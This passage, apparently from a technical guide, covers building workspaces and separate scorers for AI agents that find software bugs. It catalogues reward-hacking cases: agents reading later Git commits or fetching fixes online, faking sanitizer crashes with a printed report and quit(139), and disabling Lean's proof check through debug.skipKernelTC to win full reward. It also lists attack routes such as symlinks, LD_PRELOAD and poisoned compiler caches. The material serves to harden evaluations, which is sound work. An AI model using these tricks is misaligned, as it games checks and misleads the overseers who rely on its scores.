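The agent framework also affected how much feedback helped. In Terminus 2, a generic framework, Kimi-K2.6 solved 3.7% with feedback and 3.6% without, GLM-5.1 solved 1.7% both ways, and Qwen3.7-Max did slightly worse with feedback. In Kimi Code, its developer's own framework, Kimi-K2.6 solved 16.7% with feedback and 3.8% without, even though it queried the verifier a median of only 4 times per run, compared with 25.5 in Terminus 2. Feedback helps only if the agent uses it to improve its next attempt, and a poorly matched framework can prevent nearly all of that improvement.

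The 17-point gap does not measure how much agents lose with a submission-only interface. It overstates the loss in one respect, because CyberGym's agents already learn whether each file crashed the target, which the open-loop agents never did. However, the verifier returns only a number. That number can show that an input reached the function and missed the branch, but the agent still has to work out which part of the condition failed. Shi and colleagues recommend feedback that identifies the unmet part, which an agent with its own build can get by adding one print statement. The paper also does not make clear whether agents in the open-loop mode could compile the program. If some did, running the target helps more than the table shows.

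In the feedback mode, the agent still did not need a built target, because it sent inputs to a restricted verifier and got a number back. An operator could therefore recover some of the lost exploration by having the server return more information. For a known bug, the server could have reported to the GraphicsMagick agent that its file reached `ReadMNGImage` but not the faulty read. For unknown bugs, the server has no known path to measure against, but it could return coverage, the record of which parts of the program have run.

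Shi and colleagues also tried the second idea. They gave five models the inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, by which time it was finding little new, and a tool that listed the branches no input had reached. In runs of 12 hours per program, the agents found 13 distinct confirmed bugs in six of eleven programs. The study had no comparison group without the coverage tool, so it is unknown how many of the 13 bugs the tool accounts for.

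### Evidence on debuggers and built targets

A debugger gives an agent much more information than a distance or a list of branches, and developers have long assumed that it helps. Google's Project Naptime gave a language model a debugger in 2024, along with a code browser and a Python interpreter. But when developers add several tools at once, they can't tell from the result which ones mattered.

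EnIGMA is also built around interactive tools, including a debugger. On CyberGym it came last of four frameworks running GPT-4.1, solving 7.2% of tasks against 9.4% for OpenHands. This is weak evidence against debuggers, because a debugger needs a program to run and CyberGym's agents had to build theirs first. The four frameworks also mostly solved different tasks. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice the best single result, so a framework with a low total may still have solved tasks that the others could not.

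The designs of two newer systems show that their teams judged giving the agent a build to be worth the added risk. Xiaomi's team gives its agents the compiled harness. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a successor to CyberGym from the same Berkeley group, lets the agent work directly in the build environment, with sandboxing and restrictions against cheating. The stated reason is realism, but the tasks also partly require a build, since they run from discovery through PoC to patch and an agent needs to compile the patch it writes. The new benchmark has 920 tasks in 139 projects, according to depthfirst. These design choices don't show how many more bugs the agents find because they have a build.

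### Locating a bug without running anything

Some tasks need no running target. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to find the files that contain a vulnerability. The model gets a general description of a type of weakness, such as heap-based buffer overflow, and a terminal where it can search and read a repository but not change it. The terminal has no network access, and the number of commands is fixed. At the end, the model submits a list of file paths or declares that there is no vulnerability.

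This is stricter than CyberGym, since the agent can't even submit an input to be run. It also leaves very little to tamper with, because the scorer only compares the submitted paths with the known ones. The complete test of 500 tasks took about 15 minutes on one graphics processor and cost less than $0.002 per task. Wang and colleagues spent about $2.00 per task on each framework with GPT-4.1, though their tasks were harder.

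Accuracy is low, however. The largest model, with 3 billion parameters, reached an F1 score of 0.223. F1 combines the share of submitted files that are right with the share of vulnerable files found, and a perfect score is 1. Vijay and colleagues report that this result approaches GPT-5.5's, so small size isn't the main problem. Someone also still has to show that the bug is real, which for a memory bug usually means producing an input and running the target. Read-only access makes sense as a first stage, or as training for one, but a list of files can't replace a crash as the test of success.

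### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the experiment that would settle how much this restriction hinders an agent. The experiment would keep the model, framework, tasks and budget the same and vary only the agent's tools and permissions. One group could submit inputs and see the output, but not compile anything. A second would also get a built target to run, and a third would get a debugger and permission to edit and rebuild as well. Scoring all three groups on a separate clean copy would prevent tampering from inflating the results of the groups with more access.

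The experiment would need more tasks than SWE-Test has. If about a fifth of attempts succeed, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is roughly 6 percentage points with 300 tasks and 3 points with CyberGym's full 1,507, assuming the groups are independent and each task is run once. A model that already solves 90% of Level 1 can gain at most 10 points from a debugger, so the strongest current models would have to be tested at Level 0 or on targets with long, complicated inputs. The experimenters should also count how often agents in the first group try to build the target anyway, since CyberGym's agents did so without being prompted.

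## The agent's workspace: what goes in and what is kept out

Until someone runs that experiment, operators who give the agent a built target are assuming the extra exploration is worthwhile. Separate scoring prevents the agent's edits from affecting the score, but operators still have to keep anything that reveals the answer out of the workspace, because a copied PoC also crashes the clean target.

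### What the agent does with its tools

For the image parser, the workspace should hold the full source, the build scripts, the fuzzing harness compiled with the scorer's sanitizer, a compiler, a debugger and a fuzzer. Suppose the agent has read line 7 and writes a file with a length byte of 200, but puts only 100 bytes of data after it. The harness exits normally. To find out why, the agent adds a line to its copy of the parser, just before the length check:

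```c
    fprintf(stderr, "size=%zu len=%zu\n", size, len);
```

The agent recompiles, runs the 105-byte file again and gets `size=105 len=200`. The file is shorter than its length byte specifies, so the parser rejects it on line 5. Adding another 100 bytes of data makes it a working PoC.

A debugger can show the same two numbers without an edit, and it helps more when the agent doesn't yet know which numbers matter. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries* (2026), a study of commercial software in compiled form, the agent writes a PoC program, gets back a compiler error, a crash dump, a timeout or a clean exit, and revises the program. It can also run any debugger command, for example to inspect the call stack and the processor's registers after a crash.

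Large projects can take many minutes to compile, so the agent may prefer to build only the part it suspects:

```c
#include "image.h"
int main(void) {
    uint8_t f[205] = "IMG1";
    f[4] = 200;
    return parse_image(f, sizeof f);
}
```

Compiling this with `image.c` and the file that defines `decode` should take seconds. Once the program crashes, the agent writes the same 205 bytes to a file and runs the real harness on it.

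The agent can also leave the search to a fuzzer. Suppose the image format had a checksum as well. Nearly every file that libFuzzer mutates would fail the checksum test and never reach `memcpy`. An agent with its own copy of the code can delete the test, fuzz the rest until something crashes, and compute the right checksum for the crashing file.

The harness source is worth reading first because it determines the input format. In *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, the prompt for the PoC-writing agent makes this the first step. The prompt also lists what each sanitizer detects. For example, the agent needs a target built with MemorySanitizer to detect reads of uninitialised memory. The agent gets at most 40 attempts of three files each, and a tool for tracing an input becomes available only after 15 attempts.

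Build scripts matter most in C and C++, where projects have no standard way to compile. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, ran Claude Sonnet 4 as a repair agent on 112 historical bugs from 84 projects, with and without the evaluator's build and test scripts in the prompt. With the scripts, the share of C/C++ bugs whose patch stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%. In Rust it rose from 80% to 84%, and in Go it fell from 72.6% to 69.4%. Rust and Go both have a standard build command that an agent can guess. The C/C++ gain is five bugs out of 25 in a single run, so its size is uncertain. An agent looking for a bug may also need the build less than one that has to test a repair.

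### Edits that need no policing

An agent that deletes a checksum test makes its copy of the program crash on files that the real program rejects. An honest agent and a cheating agent might both make this edit, and if the crash check ran in the workspace, the operator would have to tell them apart.

*Mjolnir* (2026), a system for finding bugs in security firmware and hardware designs, has to do this. Its agent writes a PoC as a test inside the project's own source tree. An automatic gate marks the PoC as unverified unless the agent changed something, ran at least one harness command, and edited only test code. The gate recognises test code mainly by words such as "test" or "mock" in the file path, and it also counts build files as test code. Because Rust projects keep some tests inside ordinary source files, the gate also accepts an edit to such a file if it deletes no lines and contains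 a test marker. On its own, the gate could accept a PoC from an agent that shrank a buffer with a compiler flag.

A reviewing agent then reads the diff and rejects any PoC that modifies production code or replaces the target's logic with a mock. The reviewer may well notice the flag, but the result depends on a language model's judgment of every edit. Mjolnir can't easily avoid this, because its PoCs are code that has to run inside the project.

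An operator with a separate scorer can skip these checks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, uses a scorer that replays only the agent's patch, so changes to visible tests, installed packages, the shell or running processes don't affect the score. A bug-finding scorer doesn't even need the patch, because it runs the agent's input file on a clean rebuild of the program. An agent that shrinks the buffer on line 6 therefore earns nothing for its 37-byte file, while one that deletes a checksum test still earns the full reward if it later computes the right checksum for its file.

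An honest agent may forget that it edited the program and submit a file that crashes only its modified copy. In training, that file scores zero, just as a random file would, even if the agent had nearly found the bug. Operators can make this mistake less likely by leaving a second, unmodified build in the workspace so the agent can test its file there before submitting. They don't need to protect this build, since an agent that changes it only makes its own test less reliable.

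### The cybersecurity tasks in MiMo-V2.6

Xiaomi's team trained *MiMo-V2.6* with a built target in the workspace. In each cybersecurity task, the agent must reproduce a known bug from OSS-Fuzz. The team says OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of manually confirmed cases, more than are available for any other kind of security task. The team checks out the source at the commit where the bug was reported, compiles the fuzzing harness, and gives the agent both. The task description comes from the original sanitizer report and gives the exact error type and the function where the crash must occur. For the image parser, it would specify a heap-buffer-overflow in `parse_image`.

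The team chose bug reproduction because more advanced attacks build on it, and included the binary because human researchers work with one. It published no run without the binary, so its results can't show how much the binary helped. The team also used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 released tasks to train a 9-billion-parameter model that had already learned from MiMo's output. That model's score on an in-house test of bug reproduction rose from 31.3 to 47.0, though the test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. The two main models scored 94.0 and 95.1 on CyberGym, but the team had first corrected what it considered flaws in the benchmark's environments, so these scores are hard to compare with other developers' results.

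The MiMo-V2.6 team does not state where it runs the submitted input to compute the reward. It describes each attempt as a loop that sets up the environment, lets the agent work, evaluates the reward and cleans up, which would fit a check in either the agent's own container or a fresh one. For some coding tasks, a grading agent enters the environment in which the first agent worked. If the cybersecurity check also ran there, the edit to line 6 could earn a reward. By contrast, *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* specifies a fresh container for each submitted input. MiMo-V2.6 is therefore a precedent for the free workspace but can't be counted as one for separate scoring.

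### Answers that a separate scorer cannot recognise

The most damaging leak is the reference PoC, the operator's existing file for triggering a known bug. An operator who ran it to check that the environment works may have left it in a temporary directory, along with the sanitizer's log. The operator has to remove the file, because comparing submissions with it would catch only an exact copy. The agent could change one of the 200 data bytes in the image parser's PoC, and the file would still crash the target.

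A leftover PoC is easy to overlook when the container image comes from a patching benchmark, where the PoC is often part of the task. Le and colleagues found five security benchmarks that supply PoCs, all as binary files. In their own C/C++ tests, the agent's patch stopped the crash 92% of the time with or without access to such a file. But if the agent's task is to produce a PoC, the file gives it the answer.

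The developers' fix reveals less. A patch that adds `if (len > 64) return -1;` shows the mistake in the image parser, but the agent still has to build a file that reaches that code. On CyberGym, GPT-4.1 scored only four percentage points higher when it was given the patch and the repaired source. Stronger models might gain more.

**Version history.** A repository's Git history can contain the fix even when the agent's files predate it. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), which describes the training of coding agents, used container images with a full copy of each repository, in which the main branch was typically thousands of commits ahead of the version the agent had to repair. The agent could list the later commits, including the fix, with one command and no network access. In a run with a 9-billion-parameter model and no countermeasure, the share of attempts that looked at later commits rose from about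 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. These attempts earned 0.30 more reward on average. To remove the history, the developers deleted all branch and tag references and all links to remote copies, then had Git delete the commits that were no longer referenced.

Xiaomi's team keeps the history up to the task's own commit and removes all later commits. That is usually enough, but Le and colleagues describe a case in which an agent found the answer in an older commit. The task was to repair bluemonday, a Go library that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug description, an earlier bug had returned, so the agent looked up that bug in the history and copied the pattern of its fix. A human developer would probably have done the same. Le and colleagues normally delete the whole history and give the agent a repository with a single commit. This is safer, but *One to More, More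 to One* keeps older version tags because some projects need them to compile.

Operators who plant bugs themselves also have to make sure the workspace doesn't reveal them. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning for agents, found that SWE-smith, a collection of coding tasks, had inserted its bugs as uncommitted changes, so Git's command for showing recent edits displayed them. If an operator had removed the image parser's length check this way, an agent could have found the bug without reading the parser.

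Earlier builds can leave copies of the answer outside the source directory. In *Maco-RL* (2026), another study of training agents, a model copied a missing function from a build directory and, in a separate task, recovered code from a second source tree. The developers removed the build output, the installed copies of the project and the duplicate source. Xiaomi's team also deletes build logs, leftover patches, compiled files and caches from its coding environments, but keeps third-party libraries so that the agent can rebuild without a network.

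A bug-finding workspace can't follow the same list exactly, because the agent is supposed to get a compiled target. The operator must make sure the harness comes from the vulnerable version and no repaired build remains in the container. An agent with both versions of the image parser could compare them and find the added check.

**Network access.** An agent with a network connection can fetch what the operator has deleted. In one set of coding tasks, agents fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions, even after the Avalon-M1 developers had cleaned the history. In another set, network fetches accounted for 11 of the 19 full rewards. The developers couldn't always cut the connection, because the set-up had to download repositories and libraries. If the operator can download these while building the image, the agent can start without a connection.

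An agent with a shell can still download files when its web search is disabled. In Xiaomi's examples, agents installed a newer release of the package they were repairing, cloned the current repository, or read the project's bug tracker. Le and colleagues connect the agent's container only to an internal network with a relay to the language model. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed blocked internet access at the network level.

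A restricted connection can itself cause failures. Le and colleagues found that Claude Code was sending every shell command to a second model for a safety check, but their relay didn't support these checks, so each one hung for about 120 seconds before the command ran. At that rate, 15 commands would have used up their default limit of 30 minutes per run, and the result would have made the model look weak.

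**File permissions.** An agent can also find the answer in the operator's own files. In an early version of their system, Le and colleagues ran the agent with administrator rights and told it to consult a directory of task information that also held the developers' fix and the scoring tests. On a bug in PHP's debugger, the agent's first six actions all involved this directory, and its patch matched the official one exactly. Such permission errors affected about 5% of cases in one full run of the 112 bugs. Le and colleagues now copy only the permitted files into the agent's container and keep the rest where only the evaluator can read them.

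The tools an operator provides need the same check. The developers of Avalon-M1 traced most leaks to text that the environment returned to the agent, such as error messages or tool results with hidden metadata. A submission tool for the image parser could similarly leak the expected crash location in an error message.

### Searching for leaks before and during training

Before training, Xiaomi's team ran a "hack agent" on the prepared environments to look for exploits, giving it examples of earlier shortcuts to start from. The agent found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that the cleaning procedure had missed. The team closed them and ran the agent again. Repeated runs turned up more, and the team continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment. An agent that searches differently, or the trained model itself a few hundred training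 steps later, might still find one.

The team therefore kept checking during training by regularly reviewing transcripts. For many coding tasks, a grading agent also compared all the attempts. When the grader confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked answer, the system set that attempt's reward to zero before calculating the advantages. In a group like the earlier one, with four genuine successes and one copied answer among 16 attempts, this changes the copied attempt's advantage from +0.6875 to −0.25, so the update makes copying less likely.

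Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout the final training run. This rate is low, but it includes only hacks the grader could confirm, and with about 25,000 attempts per step it would still allow up to 500 hacks in each step. It is also weak evidence about bug finding. The team describes the cleaning and the grader mainly for coding tasks, and cybersecurity made up only 4% of the training mix, so a much higher rate of hacks in cybersecurity tasks would barely change the overall rate.

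## What passes from the workspace to the scorer

Removing leaked answers keeps the agent from copying a PoC, but it may still be able to fake one, depending on what it can submit. A clean rebuild protects only the parts of the check that the operator supplies. If the agent submits only a single input file, the operator supplies the program, the fuzzing harness, the compiler flags and the settings. If the agent can also submit a harness, the check runs on that harness, even if the operator rebuilt everything else. However, some real bugs can't be triggered by an input file alone, so an operator who accepts only input files can't score them.

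### One file of bytes

For the image parser, the whole submission can be 205 bytes. The scorer saves those bytes under its own filename and passes them to the harness. It doesn't need the original file's name, owner or permissions. A size limit stops the agent from filling the scorer's disk. A two-megabyte limit would allow every reference PoC in CyberGym and would have excluded the ten megabytes of zeros that one agent sent to Wireshark.

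The scorer also has to check that it received an ordinary file and not a symbolic link, which only points to another path. Suppose the scorer keeps the reference PoC at `/ref/poc.bin`, where the agent can't read it, and the agent submits a link to that path. If the scorer copies the link itself, the harness follows it, opens the reference PoC and crashes, so the agent earns the reward for a file it has never seen.

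Programming contests have used data-only submissions too. In the regional round of Italy's informatics olympiad, students download an input file, run their own program on it and upload the output. Audrito, Di Luigi and colleagues (2021) explain in *The Italian Job* that this lets the organisers grade very many students with few resources, because they rarely have to run a student's code. The students also upload their source code, but only for plagiarism checks. An output file can't show how fast a program ran, however, and this round sets no explicit time limits.

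Likewise, if an agent builds its PoC with a script in the workspace, the scorer never has to run that script.

### A file and a harness from a fixed list

Large projects have many entry points. An image library might have one harness for parsing pictures and another for reading their metadata, and a file that crashes the second may do nothing in the first. The operator can let the agent name a harness from a list when it submits its file. The scorer can then accept bugs in any code those harnesses reach, and the agent controls only which listed harness the scorer runs. The scorer should look the name up in its own list. If it pasted the name into a shell command instead, a name containing a semicolon could run a second command.

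The operator also has to check every harness on the list, since an agent could choose one that has a bug of its own.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, used existing harnesses in its AI Cyber Challenge, a competition for systems that find and repair bugs without human help. In the final in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked on 53 C and Java projects for about 143 hours. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the competition, list four kinds of submission:

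| Submission | What the system sends | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of vulnerability | An input that triggers a bug | 1 to 2 |
| Patch | A change to the source code that fixes the bug | 3 to 6 |
| Report assessment | A judgment on whether a static analyser's warning is valid | 0.5 to 1 |
| Bundle | Links between findings about the same bug | −7 to 7 |

The competition calls a PoC a proof of vulnerability. *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes a repair system built for the competition, specifies that the input must trigger the bug under the given harness. Each repository had between one harness, for the video decoder dav1d, and 55, for the network analysis library nDPI.

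Some projects had no harness. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper on the winning system, the organisers introduced such projects in the third exhibition round, and teams had to write their own harnesses for them. The final included five such projects, but the organisers didn't score them. The fixed list therefore kept harness code out of the scored submissions, but it also meant that discoveries in those five projects couldn't earn points.

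The report assessments show that a submission can also be too narrow. An agent that only answers "valid" or "invalid" can hardly tamper with anything, but it can guess. Eight of the 13 warnings the organisers sent out were valid, so a system that always answered "valid" would have been right eight times. The organisers reduced a system's points on a challenge if many of its submissions there were wrong, but only by 6% at an accuracy of 50%. Guessing a PoC for the image parser would almost never work, because four random bytes match the signature about once in 4.3 billion tries and the rest of the file still has to cause an overflow.

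### Scripts and programs

In *SEC-bench Pro*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks such as CyberGym for offering only a narrow entry point that takes binary input. They argue that this lets agents succeed by mutating bytes instead of studying a large codebase. That seems too harsh on CyberGym, where the agent in the GraphicsMagick run found its bug mainly by reading source code. But they are right that this format leaves out important targets. Their benchmark has 344 bugs in the JavaScript engines V8 and SpiderMonkey and in the Linux kernel. The PoC is a JavaScript file for the engines and a C program for the kernel.

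A JavaScript PoC is still one file, and the engine reads it just as the image parser reads a picture. The difference is in how much the target lets its input do. Testers usually run V8 in a small command-line program called d8, which gives scripts some extra commands. With all of them available, an agent could submit this:

```js
print("ERROR: AddressSanitizer: heap-buffer-overflow");
quit(139);
```

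The first line prints text that looks like the start of a sanitizer report. The second ends the program with exit code 139, which on Linux usually means a crash from an invalid memory access. A crash oracle that relies on the printed text or exit code would accept the file, even with an untouched V8 in a separate sandbox. The file triggers no bug, and writing it takes no knowledge of the engine.

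In an early prototype of *ExploitBench*, a benchmark of 41 V8 bugs, calling `quit(139)` could fake a crash, so Lee and Brumley (2026) blocked the command. They also disabled the commands for reading files, because a script could use them to find the scorer's secrets on disk. For tests of more advanced attacks, the scorer receives results through a separate channel that ordinary print commands can't write to.

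*ExploitGym* (2026), another exploitation benchmark, removes similar commands from V8 because a script could use them to fetch the secret that proves a successful attack. It keeps three that real PoCs need, including `Worker`, which runs code in parallel. Without `Worker`, an agent couldn't demonstrate bugs that depend on the timing of two threads.

Lee, Liu and their co-authors instead check each script against a list of permitted commands before running it. Lee and colleagues rejected 28 of nearly 4,000 submitted PoCs this way. A script may be able to avoid a check that only searches its text by assembling a command's name while it runs, for instance with `globalThis["qu" + "it"](139)`. Removing the command from the engine prevents this too. The scorer's copy of the engine then differs slightly from the published source, but the operator chose the difference and the agent can't change it.

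For some targets, the submission has to be an ordinary program that runs outside the target. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses 25 real systems, many of them web applications, with 40 bugs for which companies paid rewards. In one task, a user of the AI developer platform Lunary can delete another user's project because the server never checks who owns it. The agent's exploit logs in as one user and sends a request to delete the other's project.

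The agent works in one container, and the evaluators run its exploit in another. They run their own checks from a third, the host container, which contains the other two. When the task is to exploit a specific bug, the evaluators' check queries the database to see whether the project is gone. The exploit's printed output doesn't affect that check.

The separation is weaker when the agent has to find a bug by itself. Its exploit has to return success on the vulnerable version and failure on at least one patched version. If the scorer relies on the exploit's own return value, a program that returned success or failure at random would pass a quarter of the time with one patched version, and more often with several. The evaluators also reviewed the agents' runs by hand and would probably have caught such a program.

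Contest organisers have had to run strangers' programs for decades. In *Security of Programming Contest Systems*, Forišek proposed designing a contest grader as a secure IT system from the start. In *Security of Grading Systems*, Mareš (2021) surveys attacks on such graders, including programs that fill the disk and source code that produces enormous output when compiled. He recommends keeping the grader's trusted parts separate from the submission, running the submission in a sandbox, and connecting the two through a narrow, well-defined interface.

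The same advice applies to a bug-finding scorer, but the scorer needs a stronger sandbox. A contestant's program is not normally written to attack anything, whereas a successful JavaScript PoC corrupts the memory of the process that runs it.

### Flags, environment variables and privileges

Some bugs appear only with certain settings. If an image converter mishandles its `--resize` option, the agent must set that option to show the bug. Engine bugs may need a flag that turns on an experimental feature.

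An operator who accepts any flag lets the agent configure the check. A flag that turns on an engine's test-only commands could undo their removal. Environment variables are more dangerous because other software reads them too. AddressSanitizer takes its settings from `ASAN_OPTIONS`, including a limit on how much memory the target may request at once. A low limit can turn a valid memory request for a large image into an error report. On Linux, `LD_PRELOAD` loads a library into a program before the program's own code starts. An agent could submit a library as its "input file", name that file in the variable, and have the library print a false report.

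In *ExploitBench*, the scorer fixes both the flags and the environment variables. The agent gets the exact values at the start, so it can test its script under the same conditions. The agent can edit and rebuild V8, but the scorer runs the script on untouched binaries. These binaries are in the agent's container, so file permissions have to protect them. *SEC-bench Pro* gives the agent a list of allowed flags. For the image converter, a list containing `--resize` with a number between 1 and 10,000 would let the agent trigger the bug without controlling the rest of the command line.

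The user account that runs the PoC matters as much as any flag. A Linux administrator can do many things that an ordinary user can't, so a kernel crash that requires administrator rights is often much less serious. Lee and colleagues originally ran every kernel PoC as administrator. For bugs that an ordinary user should be able to trigger, they then replayed the successful PoCs as an ordinary user, and 49 of GPT-5.5's 73 and 43 of GPT-5.4's 46 no longer worked.

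The scorer now sets the account for each bug and records which account the program used. Most of GPT-5.5's earlier PoCs had depended on a privilege that the scorer gave them, but the model could usually manage without it. In new runs under this rule, it still solved 78 of the 98 bugs that an ordinary user can reach.

### Patches and new harnesses

A separate verifier that rebuilds everything from scratch can still accept a false answer if the submission contains settings for the check. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for detecting reward hacking, describes such a case from Terminal-Bench 3. The agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each finished proof proves its statement.

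The agent edited the proof's source file to add the option `debug.skipKernelTC`, which turns off the kernel's check, and then wrote an invalid proof. The verifier applied the agent's patch to its own copy of the project and rebuilt it. Lean read the option from the source file, skipped the check and reported no error, so the agent received the full reward of 1.00.

The same agent had earlier tried to edit the project's build cache and abandoned the attempt. Separation kept that edit from reaching the verifier because the cache wasn't part of the patch, but it didn't keep out the option, which was inside the source file that the verifier had to accept.

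The operator could reject any patch that mentions this option. Zheng and colleagues argue that this addresses only one symptom, because it doesn't determine which files may enter the check or what happens when the verifier reads settings the agent wrote. It would be more robust to pass the finished proof to a second copy of the kernel, whose settings the submission can't change.

Coding benchmarks have the same weakness. Houlamy and colleagues point out that SWE-bench applies the agent's patch in a fresh container but then reads the result from the test log. The fresh container therefore doesn't stop the nine-line configuration file that defeated SWE-bench Verified, since that file can be part of the patch.

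A harness written by the agent creates the equivalent problem for bug finding. There is a good reason to accept one, because existing harnesses often miss whole parts of a project. But the agent could then submit a harness that passes the image parser too large a size, the trick described earlier:

```c
#include "image.h"
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse_image(data, size + 100);   /* 100 bytes too many */
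    return 0;
}
```

It comes with a five-byte file that has the signature and a length byte of 50, but no data. AddressSanitizer correctly reports a heap-buffer-overflow in `parse_image`, even though the operator rebuilt the parser from untouched source.

In the Lean case, the submission turned off the check. Here the sanitizer works, but the crash counts as a bug only if the caller, which the agent wrote, respects the parser's interface. The rule that `size` must be the true length may appear in the documentation or nowhere, so a program can't easily verify that a harness follows it. The harness also runs in the same process as the target and could print a false report.

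An operator can let the agent write any harness in its workspace, then require the final input to trigger the bug through an existing harness or the project's own command-line program. The agent would get no credit for bugs that neither can reach. If those bugs matter, the operator can collect proposed harnesses separately, have someone who knows the project review them, and add the good ones to the fixed list for later tasks.

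There is no reason to accept a patch to the target when the agent only has to find bugs, but some tasks also require it to repair them. In those tasks, the scorer has to run the PoC on the original program before it applies the patch. Otherwise, the agent could plant a bug with its patch and trigger it with its PoC. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the organisers checked each patch separately against the original project and later reviewed the patches by hand. They also tested patches against every team's PoCs, so a repair that blocked only its own team's input could fail.

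### Taking the files out of the workspace

After the operator decides what the agent may send, it still has to be fetched from a container the agent controls. For this step, SplitBench, the grading framework by Houlamy and colleagues, has each task declare the directories meant for the agent's work, with a limit on the number of files and their total size. For the image parser, the task could declare one directory, with a limit of one file and two megabytes.

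SplitBench first stops the workspace so that no leftover process can change the files. A separate capture container then compares every file in the declared directories with the original image to find those that changed. The container has no network connection and runs nothing from the workspace.

The capture container still reads files that the agent wrote, and a malformed file might exploit the software in the container. Trusted code outside the container checks the returned files against the declared directories and limits, and makes its own list of them with a hash of each. An agent that took over the container would gain nothing, because it could pass on only files that it could have saved in those directories anyway.

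SplitBench copies the listed files onto a fresh instance of the original image. It keeps their contents, type and whether they are executable, but no other permissions. The replaced download utility from the earlier Terminal-Bench case would not be copied, because it was outside the declared directories.

Leaving files behind also helps score honest work correctly. Houlamy and colleagues graded 1,374 attempts with both SplitBench and the benchmarks' own graders, and the results differed for 18. In 12 of these, the agent had changed the test files to fit its own code or added tests that didn't compile, and the original grader had used them. A bug finder that adjusts a harness while debugging could cause a similar error if the harness were copied to the scorer with its PoC.

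Some work doesn't fit into a set of files. The team tried to convert 202 coding tasks. It excluded three because the result was a running process, five because they needed special privileges or system directories, and two because the result lay outside any directory the team could declare. Strict rules can also reject good work by mistake. Seven attempts at two converted tasks went ungraded because they contained symbolic links, which those tasks should have allowed.

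Most bug finding avoids these difficulties because the PoC is already a file. A server bug that appears only after hours of particular traffic would be harder to capture, unless the agent can write a script that recreates the traffic.

SplitBench captures the work once, at the end, and gives the agent no feedback. A bug finder gains more from submitting several times, and the operator can allow this without stopping the workspace if the scorer copies each submitted file once, then checks and runs that copy. If the scorer checked the file's size in the workspace and copied it afterwards, a background process could swap the file in between. *ExploitBench* allows unlimited submissions and returns only a list of the capabilities the agent has shown, without the target's output. The agent therefore learns little about how the scorer works, but it has to use its own build to find out why a script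 failed.

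## Rebuilding the target from untouched source and build scripts

The scorer has to run the agent's submission on a target that behaves like the program the developers published, so the operator builds that target from files the agent could never change. Building the image parser takes a single compiler command. The first attempt to build a project with fifteen dependencies for a bug from 2018 will probably fail, because the libraries, compilers and download links the build relies on have changed since 2018.

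### From a commit to a stored image

The operator begins by pinning, or fixing the exact version of, everything that goes into the build. A Git commit hash pins the project's source, since a change to any file would change the hash. The compiler, the system tools and the libraries need the same treatment. For the image parser, the Dockerfile could look like this:

```dockerfile
FROM builder@sha256:5c1e...
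ADD image-parser-3f9a2c.tar /src/
ADD deps.tar /deps/
COPY build.sh /src/
RUN --network=none /src/build.sh
```

The first line selects the compiler image by its digest. The image's maintainer can move a tag such as `builder:latest` to a newer version, and the next build would then use a different compiler. The two archives contain the parser's source at one commit and the libraries it needs. The last line runs the build script without a network connection, so the script can't fetch anything the operator hasn't already saved and checked.

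Many old build scripts download files while they compile, so they fail when the rebuild has no network access. The operator can run such a script once with a connection, save every file it fetches, and point the script at the saved copies.

For the parser, `build.sh` needs only one command:

```sh
clang -g -O1 -fsanitize=address,fuzzer \
  image.c decode.c harness.c -o /out/image_fuzzer
```

Compiler flags partly determine which inputs crash the target. For example, at a higher optimisation level, the compiler can remove a faulty read whose result the program never uses, and a genuine PoC for that bug would then no longer cause a crash.

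After the build, the operator runs the known PoC, checks that the expected report appears, stores the image and records its digest. Each scoring run then starts a new container from that digest. The containers share the image's read-only files, and each writes its changes to a separate layer, so the machine doesn't have to copy gigabytes every time. When the run ends, the scorer deletes the container, along with any changes the PoC made to its files.

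### What else the agent must be unable to change

A build reads many files besides the project's source, and the agent can tamper with the target through any it can write to.

A compiler cache such as ccache saves the compiled form of each source file under a hash of the source and the flags. When a later build needs the same file with the same flags, it reuses the saved result instead of compiling the file again. If the workspace and the rebuild share a cache, the agent can replace the saved result for the published `image.c` with one compiled from its own version, in which the buffer has 16 bytes. The rebuild then reads the published source, computes the correct hash, and links the agent's code. The 37-byte file from the earlier example crashes the rebuilt target, even though its source files all match the published ones.

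Operators often keep a local mirror of public packages so that builds don't depend on outside servers. If the agent can upload to that mirror, it can leave an altered library under the same name and version number. The operator can keep the altered library out of the build by recording a hash for every package and checking it before the build starts.

A mounted volume is a directory on the host machine that also appears inside a container. Google's tool for reproducing old OSS-Fuzz bugs changes the project's source outside the container and mounts it just before compilation, according to *ARVO*, a paper on rebuilding such bugs (Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues, 2026). If the same directory were also mounted in the agent's workspace, the agent's edits would go straight into the rebuild.

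An agent with access to the host's container controls or the image registry could also replace the finished image and reuse its tag. The replacement would have a different digest, so a scorer that selects the image by its original digest would never run it.

An operator who finishes the build before the agent starts avoids most of these problems. In training, though, agents from earlier steps may have left something in a shared cache, so the build machine should share no writable storage with any workspace. This separation has to last for the whole training run if the operator rebuilds for every scoring, but only until the build is finished if the operator stores an image and reuses it.

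### Why old targets fail to build

OSS-Fuzz typically keeps the program that crashed but not the environment it was built in. An operator could score PoCs on the archived program, but would still have to reconstruct the build environment for an agent that is supposed to add print statements and recompile.

To see how often this succeeds, Mei and colleagues picked 100 OSS-Fuzz bugs at random and tried to rebuild each one and trigger its crash, first with Google's tool and then with their own system, ARVO. They grouped the results by the number of separate components in the build:

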